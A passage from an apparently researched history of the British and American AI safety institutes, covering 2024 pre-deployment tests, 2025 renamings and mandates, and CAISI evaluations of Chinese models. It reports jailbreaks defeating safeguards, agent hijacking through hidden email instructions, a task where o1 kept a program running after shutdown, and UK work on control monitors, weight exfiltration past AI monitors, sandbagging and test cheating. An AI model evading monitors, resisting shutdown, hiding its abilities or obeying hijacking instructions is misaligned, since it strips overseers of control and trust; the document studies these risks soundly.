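|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
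| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| Machine-learning tasks | UK AISI | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Hacking

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a simulated system to find a hidden string of text. US AISI took 40 from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four professional-level competitions. Each model had a standard set of security tools and ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The headline score counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

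Sonnet solved 13 challenges and o1-preview solved 14, a difference well within the margin of error. The o1 model solved 18, or 45%. Its ten-point lead over o1-preview is more credible than its standard error of 8 percentage points would imply, because every model attempted the same challenges and o1 solved all those that any other model solved, plus three cryptography puzzles that no other model solved. In ten attempts at each of those puzzles, it solved one every time, one three times and one once.

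UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately by its staff and outside experts. Experts rated the difficulty of each using levels such as "technical non-expert", which might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional security experience. The models again had ten attempts and a full set of security tools. Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges and 36% of the 14 apprentice ones. No model solved any of three harder challenges.

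The British testers also retried three challenges that Sonnet had failed, this time manually giving it hints or correcting its course. On one challenge, Sonnet consistently found two of three security flaws, but the testers saw no sign that it could exploit the third, which was the core of the task. It didn't complete the other two challenges either. These failures are better evidence of a real limit than failures in automated tests, because the testers had ruled out some simpler explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction.

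The apprentice-level scores can't support any ranking of the models. The upgraded Sonnet's 36% is five challenges out of 14 and the June version's 29% is four, so the upgrade solved only one more. In December UK AISI counted 13 challenges at this level and gave the same upgraded Sonnet 46%, or six. For o1, the overview of the December report gives 46%, but the detailed results give 36%, as does the public summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. No whole number of successes out of 13 comes to 36%, so either somebody made a mistake or the testers scored some challenges in a way they didn't describe.

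### Biology

Only US AISI published biology results. It used 1,166 questions from five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. More than half were about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The others covered planning how to copy DNA (cloning), finding faults in laboratory protocols, and interpreting figures and tables from papers. The benchmark's creators had tested experts with PhD-level knowledge, which gave US AISI a human score for comparison. The experts could skip questions, so US AISI gave them the score expected from a random guess on each one they skipped.

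The models could use Python with specialist biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the experts also had access to tools. Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences and about as well on tables, but significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The o1 model matched the experts only on tables. US AISI showed these results as charts with error bars and gave no exact scores.

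In follow-up tests, the software tools greatly improved Sonnet's performance on sequences but had no clear effect on cloning. US AISI then asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most common answer, which raised its score to the experts' level. A tester who asked each question once would have reported a weakness that a user could overcome by repeating the questions, without changing the model.

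US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without multiple-choice options. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had reached some of their earlier answers by eliminating bad options. But the stricter format had its own problem, because many of the o1 answers it marked wrong were off by only one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

All these questions were about ordinary laboratory work that could help a vaccine researcher as much as an attacker. The testers did not examine knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI wrote in December that it was still unsure what o1's biological abilities meant for real-world risk, and it recommended uplift studies with people doing hands-on laboratory work.

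### Software and AI development

The institutes tested programming partly because a model that can improve AI systems might speed up AI progress, or help someone build a more dangerous specialised model. US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to make a machine-learning model faster or more accurate. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting model, and 100% means matching the best human result. The agent had internet access and the usual programming tools.

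In the November report, the upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% over nine tasks, with five attempts at each and a standard error of about 7 points. The June version scored 46% in the detailed table and 48% in the overview. US AISI found no statistically significant difference between the two models. In December it allowed ten attempts of up to 100 messages, instead of five of up to 60, and averaged eight tasks. The upgraded Sonnet then scored 49% and the June version 30%. Dropping one task explains little of the change, because the November scores without it would have been about 58% and 44%. The models were the same, but the new settings and chance moved the June version's score by about as much as the gaps between many of the models in the table.

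UK AISI used 14 families of tasks, over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The tasks ranged from five-minute jobs to ones that would take an expert many hours, and included repairing faulty servers, debugging code and answering questions that required web searches. UK AISI usually gave a model ten attempts at a task and reported its average success rate. Sonnet scored 66% on software engineering, barely above its June version's 64%, but did clearly better than that version on general reasoning. All the models failed almost every attempt at the longer machine-learning tasks. Staff who read some of Sonnet's attempts at one of these tasks found that it tried many approaches but never tested a program on a small sample of the data first.

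In the same report, o1 scored 50% on software engineering and Sonnet scored 67%. Much of the gap came from a family of tasks in which some of the tools give faulty results and the model has to notice. On those tasks o1 succeeded 24% of the time and Sonnet 72%, each with a standard error of 2 points. But OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The low score may therefore be a poor measure of the product OpenAI sold.

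UK AISI had its own data problems in the Sonnet test. It attempted some tasks fewer times than it intended, and it thought it might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model. Because of such mistakes, a low score may understate what the model could do. The institute disclosed these problems, which counts in favour of its honesty.

### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so a safeguards test would have revealed little about the finished product.

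Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards. US AISI used publicly available jailbreaks to get the model to answer most of the harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI also tried methods it had developed privately and judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Several attacks that had worked on the June version also worked, unchanged, on the upgrade.

These were the clearest findings in either report, but NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* noted that earlier research had found the same vulnerability in other AI systems, and that developers can also prevent misuse in ways the institutes had not tested. A jailbroken model can help an attacker only as far as its abilities allow, and the capability scores in late 2024 were modest.

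### What 32.5% says about danger

Sonnet solved 32.5% of the American hacking challenges at least once in ten tries. Its average success rate on a single try was 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 points. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, and the lower one to an attacker who gets a single chance.

Sonnet's 32.5% score also depended on the mix of challenges. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each one. Sonnet solved 11 of the 14 that took up to 32 minutes, and two others that took 52 and 75 minutes. It solved none of the 16 that took longer. A benchmark with more quick challenges would have given Sonnet a higher score, and one with only those 16 would have given it zero. The percentage is therefore less useful than knowing that Sonnet solved most challenges that took skilled teams about half an hour or less,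 and few that took longer.

The 32.5% figure also doesn't measure the chance that Sonnet could break into a company. Puzzle designers make sure there is a flaw to find, and the flag confirms success. A real attacker has to choose a target that may have no accessible flaw, avoid the people defending it, and then use the access to make money or do damage. US AISI listed several relevant skills that it had not tested, including deceiving staff, developing malware and moving between machines inside a network.

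The score is also an underestimate for other reasons. The testers spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so a well-funded attacker could do more. Someone who already knows how to hack might need the model's help with only one difficult step. US AISI found that cutting the number of messages from 100 to 50 reduced Sonnet's success rate by less than one percentage point. That suggests extra messages would have helped only a little, but it doesn't rule out gains from better tools or a better agent.

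The comparison with o1-preview may be the most useful part of the result, because anyone could already use that model and it scored 35%. On this evidence, releasing the upgraded Sonnet added little to the hacking help already available to the public. The scores in the reports could not show whether that existing level of help was acceptable.

### Where the two institutes agreed

The institutes ran separate tests and then discussed methods and interpretation. US AISI relied mostly on public benchmarks, which outsiders can rerun but models may have memorised. UK AISI wrote many of its own hacking challenges and kept them private, which reduces that risk but requires readers to trust the institute. Sonnet scored slightly lower on UK AISI's private challenges than on its public ones, but the institute had too few challenges to tell whether memorisation was the cause.

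UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models "at this time" and gave no reason. In May it had published chemistry and biology scores without naming the models, and a government might well not want to reveal which product is best at dangerous biology. The public had only the American results, so outsiders could not check whether the two institutes agreed in the domain where many people feared the worst outcome.

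The two institutes agreed about Sonnet's safeguards. In their hacking tests, both found Sonnet roughly level with its rivals, but they differed on o1, which was clearly the best model in the American test but no better than Sonnet, and possibly worse, in the British one. The choice of challenges could explain the difference, since o1's extra successes in the American test were all in cryptography. NIST cautiously concluded in its summary that o1 was largely on a par with the other models except in that field.

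The two institutes' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers would be. US AISI ran its hacking and machine-learning tests on Inspect, the software that UK AISI had released in May, so a fault in that software could have affected both institutes' results. Sharing tools saves time and makes results easier to compare, but it gives someone who distrusts one institute's methods less reason to be reassured by the other's results.

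### How people received the tests

The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had tested for a limited time with limited resources, and they expected users to discover techniques they had missed. UK AISI tried only one agent design in the hacking tests and said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

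Public reaction was sparse. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the Sonnet results "raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety" and showed the importance of US AISI's work. It pointed to the safeguards and to Sonnet's performance in biology with the help of software tools. The finding on safeguards supports its concern. The biology result is weaker support, because Sonnet beat the experts in only one of the five categories and did significantly worse than them in three.

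Supporters of state testing could point out that two governments had obtained unreleased models from two competing companies, found a serious weakness in one and published it, naming the product. An institute captured by the industry might have preferred to leave that out. Security hawks had another reason to trust the o1 test, because experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had helped US AISI test the model's hacking abilities, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security had helped with the biology tests. The reports show that the institutes could test models before release, but they don't record any change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the findings, so they give no evidence that the tests made a release safer.

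Pessimists could take the institutes' caveats as reasons not to feel reassured. The test of o1 was short and used an early version with faulty tool use, and such weak elicitation makes a low score uninformative. The tests also barely addressed the fear that an AI system might escape human control. One British task came close. Testers told the model to make sure that a program kept working after the model had been shut down, and o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts. The reports did not address whether a model would try this without instructions.

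Neither model proved much more dangerous than products already on sale, and Anthropic and OpenAI released them based on their own testing. An optimist could therefore ask whether the joint tests were necessary. But nobody could have known the results in advance, and even a first run that finds little gives later testers a baseline. The objection would be stronger if the tests had delayed the releases or cost the companies a great deal, and neither report mentions a delay.

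Critics focused on present harms could complain that the institutes had again left out bias. The two governments' tests covered hacking, biology and software, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own testing of o1 for bias. The company's document for o1 included evaluations of bias and false statements.

Any reassurance the scores gave did not last, because later models far exceeded them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Mythos, from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

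## 2025: both institutes drop "safety" from their names

The British and American institutes published their joint report on o1 in December 2024. Within six months, the British government and the new Trump administration had each removed "safety" from their institute's name. The British government exaggerated when it said the work would stay the same, and so did the Trump administration when it promised a break with the past.

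### Britain, February 2025

The British change came days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios reported in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. British officials complained that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The House of Lords Library later explained that the declaration mainly concerned inclusivity and sustainability, so the refusal is weak evidence of what ministers thought about catastrophic risks.

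On 14 February Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. He said the name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre.

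"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the UK government's announcement. Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, added that the focus had been on security "from the start". But ministers announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 Sunak had promised that it would explore all risks, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". The institute had invited grant applications on such subjects, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

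The institute's published tests had left bias out, which makes Kyle's claim of continuity more plausible. Ministers were giving up a promise on which the institute had shown little progress in public. Even so, people worried about present harms lost the ability to hold the institute to that promise.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, and pointed to two other programmes in his department that would deal with bias instead. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways of tackling bias and discrimination, and the other programme works on assuring that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Kyle did not suggest that either would test frontier models, so MPs still did not know who, if anyone, would check those models for bias before release.

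In the letter, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which the original announcement had not mentioned. Nor had it included his warning, citing an international report led by Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from people misusing models and also "from the models themselves". Pessimists had feared that the new name meant the institute would stop studying the second kind of risk.

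### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute had tested the year before. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it on 13 February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) set out plans to explore how AI could help people find government information and services, and to look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and leaves future procurement decisions open.

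Under one clause, Anthropic and the institute would continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The same document therefore covered both the government's hopes of using Anthropic's products and its testing of them. The department wanted the company's help with public services and economic growth, but it also employed the people who might have to report that the company's next model was dangerous.

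The deal was not exclusive, and that December ministers signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Signing with several companies made favouritism towards one less likely, but gave the department a commercial interest in more of the companies its institute tested. The department later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for the government's website, work that Anthropic described as building on its own memorandum. These arrangements are a reason to watch for commercial pressure on the testers, though none of the critics quoted at the time pointed to a test result that the agreement had changed.

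### AI Now's objection and Kyle's answer

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, was concerned about the institute's links to defence and industry. Khlaaf warned that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train frontier models, and welcomed signs that the institute might investigate such risks. But Khlaaf feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would clear systems for military use before they were ready, and argued that proper evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

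Kyle's messages to Parliament did not mention AI Now, but they dealt with some of the same issues. In his letter to Onwurah, he said the institute worked with the defence laboratory to assess scientific abilities of AI that could have both peaceful and military uses. He thus presented the defence scientists as helping to find dangers. This is a reasonable answer to part of the objection, since testing whether a model can help with chemical weapons requires people who understand them. It does not rule out the Ministry of Defence using the findings to choose models for itself.

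In a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships with the companies", and he did not propose to insulate it from industry. He thought these partnerships made testing possible, whereas Khlaaf saw them as a threat to its independence. The institute had no legal right to inspect models, so it could not easily have been as independent of the companies as Khlaaf wanted.

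### Washington's institute in doubt

The American institute's survival was in doubt from the start of 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office, although this did not abolish US AISI. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had already left, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, announced in early February that she was leaving too. The institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit.

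On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. Most were on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. US AISI was new, so most of its staff were on probation. The cuts were part of a government-wide programme led by Elon Musk, and Axios could not determine whether officials were targeting AI safety or just the employees who were easiest to fire. The plan also covered more than half of the staff in NIST's semiconductor programme, which suggests that hostility to AI safety was not the only reason.

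The institute's defenders mostly appealed to national security and competition with China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts would remove the "eyes and ears" the country needed to spot nuclear and biological risks (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the cuts "a gift to China". Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had given the institute's defenders some hope at his confirmation hearing by praising NIST's scientists and its work on AI standards.

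In February 2025 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said he would reintroduce a bill to turn the US institute into the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that by April the president's instruction to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their outside partners.

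### Lutnick's new centre

On 3 June Lutnick announced that US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the next day. Lutnick's complaint also fit the old institute poorly, since it relied on voluntary agreements and had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

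The department gave CAISI six tasks. It would help write guidelines and voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the foreign ones. It would coordinate with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The centre would also be the industry's main contact in government for testing and research. The wording of this list barely changed when the centre took its third name in autumn 2026.

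The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The wording allows for other risks but favours those that testers can already demonstrate. Nobody had demonstrated a lasting loss of control over an advanced AI system, so an official who wanted CAISI to study that risk would need to argue for it, perhaps by testing for the skills an AI would need to escape human control.

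In July the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the centre a larger role in a strategy to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, CAISI's tasks under the plan included bringing AI experts into government, developing tests, monitoring progress at home and abroad, and sharing its findings. The plan's recommendations did not legally bind any agency.

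Under the plan, NIST was also to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with the Communist Party's directives, according to *Trump's Plan for AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risks, which the Biden administration had created US AISI to help put into practice. CSET pointed out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation. The administration was still interested in what AI systems told people about politics, but it had changed which biases it wanted the government to look for. CAISI began publishing tests of Chinese models that September.

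### The old and new mandates

The table compares what each government said its institute was for.

| | UK AISI in 2023 | UK AISI from February 2025 | US AISI in 2023–24 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from AI | Build evidence on the most serious AI risks to keep the country safe | Advance the science of AI safety through guidelines, tools and tests | Help industry test and secure AI, and support American innovation |
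| Risks named | Misuse, social harms, weak safeguards, loss of human control | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime, and risks from the models themselves | Weapons risks, misleading AI-generated content, "known impacts" | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors in foreign systems |
| Risks dropped | – | Bias and freedom of speech | – | None explicitly, but the mandate omits AI-generated content and harms to society |
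| Partners | AI companies, security agencies, outside researchers | The same, with closer links to defence and the Home Office | AI companies, UK AISI, federal agencies, universities, civil society | AI companies, and defence, intelligence and other federal agencies |
| Powers | Voluntary access only | Voluntary access only | Voluntary access only | Voluntary access only |

Pessimists may have cared more about the lack of new powers than about the new names. In January 2025 the British government said it intended to establish the institute in law. By the end of the year it had not published a bill, and the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs she was considering acting in specific areas instead of passing one "big all-encompassing bill".

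### Staff and money before and after

UK AISI grew from more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. Its chair stayed, as did Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield. This continuity supports Kyle's claim that the work would not change, but the people who had worried about the institute's ties to safety advocates could take it as evidence that those ties had survived too.

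CAISI had more tasks than US AISI but little more money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, the same maximum that Schumer had announced for US AISI in 2024. It also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years and agreed before the renaming. The Institute for Progress therefore put its funding for 2026 at about $15 million. It estimated that a basic version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to carry out all its tasks would cost $84 million. The White House later asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. The request suggests that the administration wanted to keep the centre open, but until Congress approved the money, CAISI lacked the funding to carry out much of its mandate.

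### What the British tested next

In May 2025 UK AISI published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*, which named six areas of risk: cyberattacks, science that could be misused, crime, autonomous systems, effects on society, and AI's influence on people. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. Because these often missed the most a model could do, the team had also started using experts to probe models by hand. The manual probing was meant to improve on the weak elicitation that had limited the joint tests.

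Criminal misuse was a newer subject. The institute and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without alerting a company's auditors. Some requests were plainly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. Staff reworded or repeated the requests to make a larger set and put them to several models. An AI system then graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. The institute acknowledged that these tests used only text and one request at a time. They measured whether a model would cooperate but did not measure how much it would help a criminal.

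The agenda still included research on harms to society, so Meyer's claim in February that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" was too strong. The team studying AI's influence on people ran experiments on persuasion, deception and one-sided emotional attachment to chatbots. Another team, new in 2025, planned to track threats such as overreliance on AI and economic disruption from changes in the labour market. Bias and discrimination did not appear among the institute's listed priorities, so Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was right about that specific loss.

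### Loss of control

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the possibility of AI "running amok". Kyle's letter contradicted this within days, and the institute's later work was stronger evidence against it. In March the AI Security Institute was recruiting for two teams working on loss of control, according to its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*.

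The control team assumes that a model might try to undermine the people using it, and tests whether their precautions would still work. Researchers set up a simulated workplace with protections such as a second AI system that watches for suspicious behaviour. A "red team", which plays the attacker, then uses a stand-in model to try to get past the protections. If it succeeds, the researchers have found a weakness before a real model could exploit it. The alignment team works on making models behave as people intend in the first place. The institute thought this necessary because it expected control methods to become unreliable once models were too capable for human auditors to follow.

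By May the institute had also built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model had to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system detecting it. The institute also planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This would be a serious problem for any evaluator, because a model that hid its abilities could get a reassuring report.

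In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* listed Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers, with Amazon providing up to £5 million in computing credits. The advisers included Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, a non-profit that had worked with the original taskforce. The project strengthened the institute's links to safety researchers, which some optimists already distrusted. Critics of the companies could also object that Anthropic was now helping to pay for research led by a body that tested its models.

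In October the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that his agency, GCHQ and the institute should be thinking about AI systems that might evade human control, though he said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". "Security" in Britain had therefore come to include loss of control, the danger that many pessimists fear most.

Less is on record about American work on loss of control. The subject does not appear in CAISI's mandate, although the Action Plan called for major investment in AI control and in interpretability (the study of how models work internally), according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Institute for Progress listed working with outside researchers on these subjects as one of CAISI's tasks. But it judged that even with $26 million, CAISI could not afford to join the Pentagon's research agency in such work, and CAISI had much less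 than that.

CAISI did publish research on models that cheat in tests, which is relevant to whether people can trust an AI system's behaviour, but it presented this mainly as a measurement problem. The old US AISI had not published much on loss of control either, and in the joint tests of late 2024 the only task close to that subject was British. The evidence therefore shows that Britain invested heavily in loss of control while CAISI's published work concentrated on other things, but it does not show that the renaming stopped a large American programme on the subject.

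### The international network

The two institutes belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), the members called the change a "re-focus" on their long-term priorities, especially testing methods.

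In June, Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, doubted that the network would survive CAISI's nationalist mandate. But the United States stayed in it, and CAISI hosted members in San Diego that December to discuss automated tests. Ten countries and blocs could evidently still cooperate on how to measure AI, perhaps because they didn't need to agree as much on which dangers mattered.

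### How people read the new names

Some observers thought the governments had abandoned safety. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, called the London announcement "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The timing fits Meyer's explanation, but British ministers gave other reasons, and their institute later expanded work that the Trump administration did not emphasise.

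*Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argued that industry and national security had displaced universities and civil society at CAISI. The Trump administration completed a change that, by Oduro's account, had begun under Biden. When NIST was planning US AISI in late 2023, it proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to address bias in every working group, but NIST did not, and the proposed group became one on safety and security.

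Others welcomed a narrower remit. Charlie Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the plan for recognising that powerful AI might create new national security risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also supported CAISI's role in testing for such risks. Supporters could point to governments' secret knowledge, and could also argue that a small team does better work when it covers only a few subjects.

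It is harder to defend the British choice by arguing that security threats are easier to measure. Ministers dropped bias, which had already caused scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain itself, as Birtwistle pointed out, and kept loss of control, which remained a possible future danger. They could justify this by the scale of what might go wrong, or by saying that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias, but not by the strength of the evidence alone.

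A third view was that the new language had protected the work. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the American change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", and credited this to support from both parties, industry and the public. In February a former senior Commerce Department official had complained that the administration was "allergic" to the word "safety". Five months later, the administration gave the renamed centre a leading role in testing for national security risks.

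This sequence of events is consistent with a deliberate effort to save the institute, but does not prove there was one. Lutnick presented the change as a new purpose for the centre, and he may have meant it. Even if the new wording was meant to protect the institute's work, it can also change that work. A manager who must show that each project addresses a "demonstrable" risk or helps American industry will probably approve different projects from one whose job is to advance the science of safety.

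The new names could also affect whom each body persuaded. Optimists might be more likely to believe warnings from a centre that was devoted to innovation and served as the industry's main contact in government, but pessimists might be less likely to believe its reassurances. Security hawks had the clearest reason to be pleased, because both bodies now worked openly on the threats that hawks cared about most. Critics focused on present harms had little reason to trust either body more than before.

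## September 2025 to May 2026: US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan gave it that task. It tested models from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model had shocked investors in January with its ability and low cost. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology and so had an obvious interest in the result. Any bias from rivalry with China should be easiest to find in CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

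### The first DeepSeek report

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini (a cheaper version) and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Like DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

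The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 40% on Cybench, the public hacking challenges that US AISI had used in 2024.

CAISI measured what it cost to finish a task, which depends on a model's list price, how much text it writes and how often it retries. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

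CAISI also tested the models' resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

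Finally, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models did. According to Ticong, the rate for V3.1 was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

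In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released that month. CAISI published the scores in December beside those of models it had already tested. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
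| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | School mathematics contest | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
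| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School mathematics contest | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, though by less than one problem in 58.

CAISI also put its political questions to Kimi in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures are not comparable with September's, because CAISI had expanded the set of questions. R1-0528 remained the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

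### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

CAISI (2026) published the third evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May. It covered only capability and cost, and CAISI released no security or political results with it. The table again shows percentages, except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
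| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
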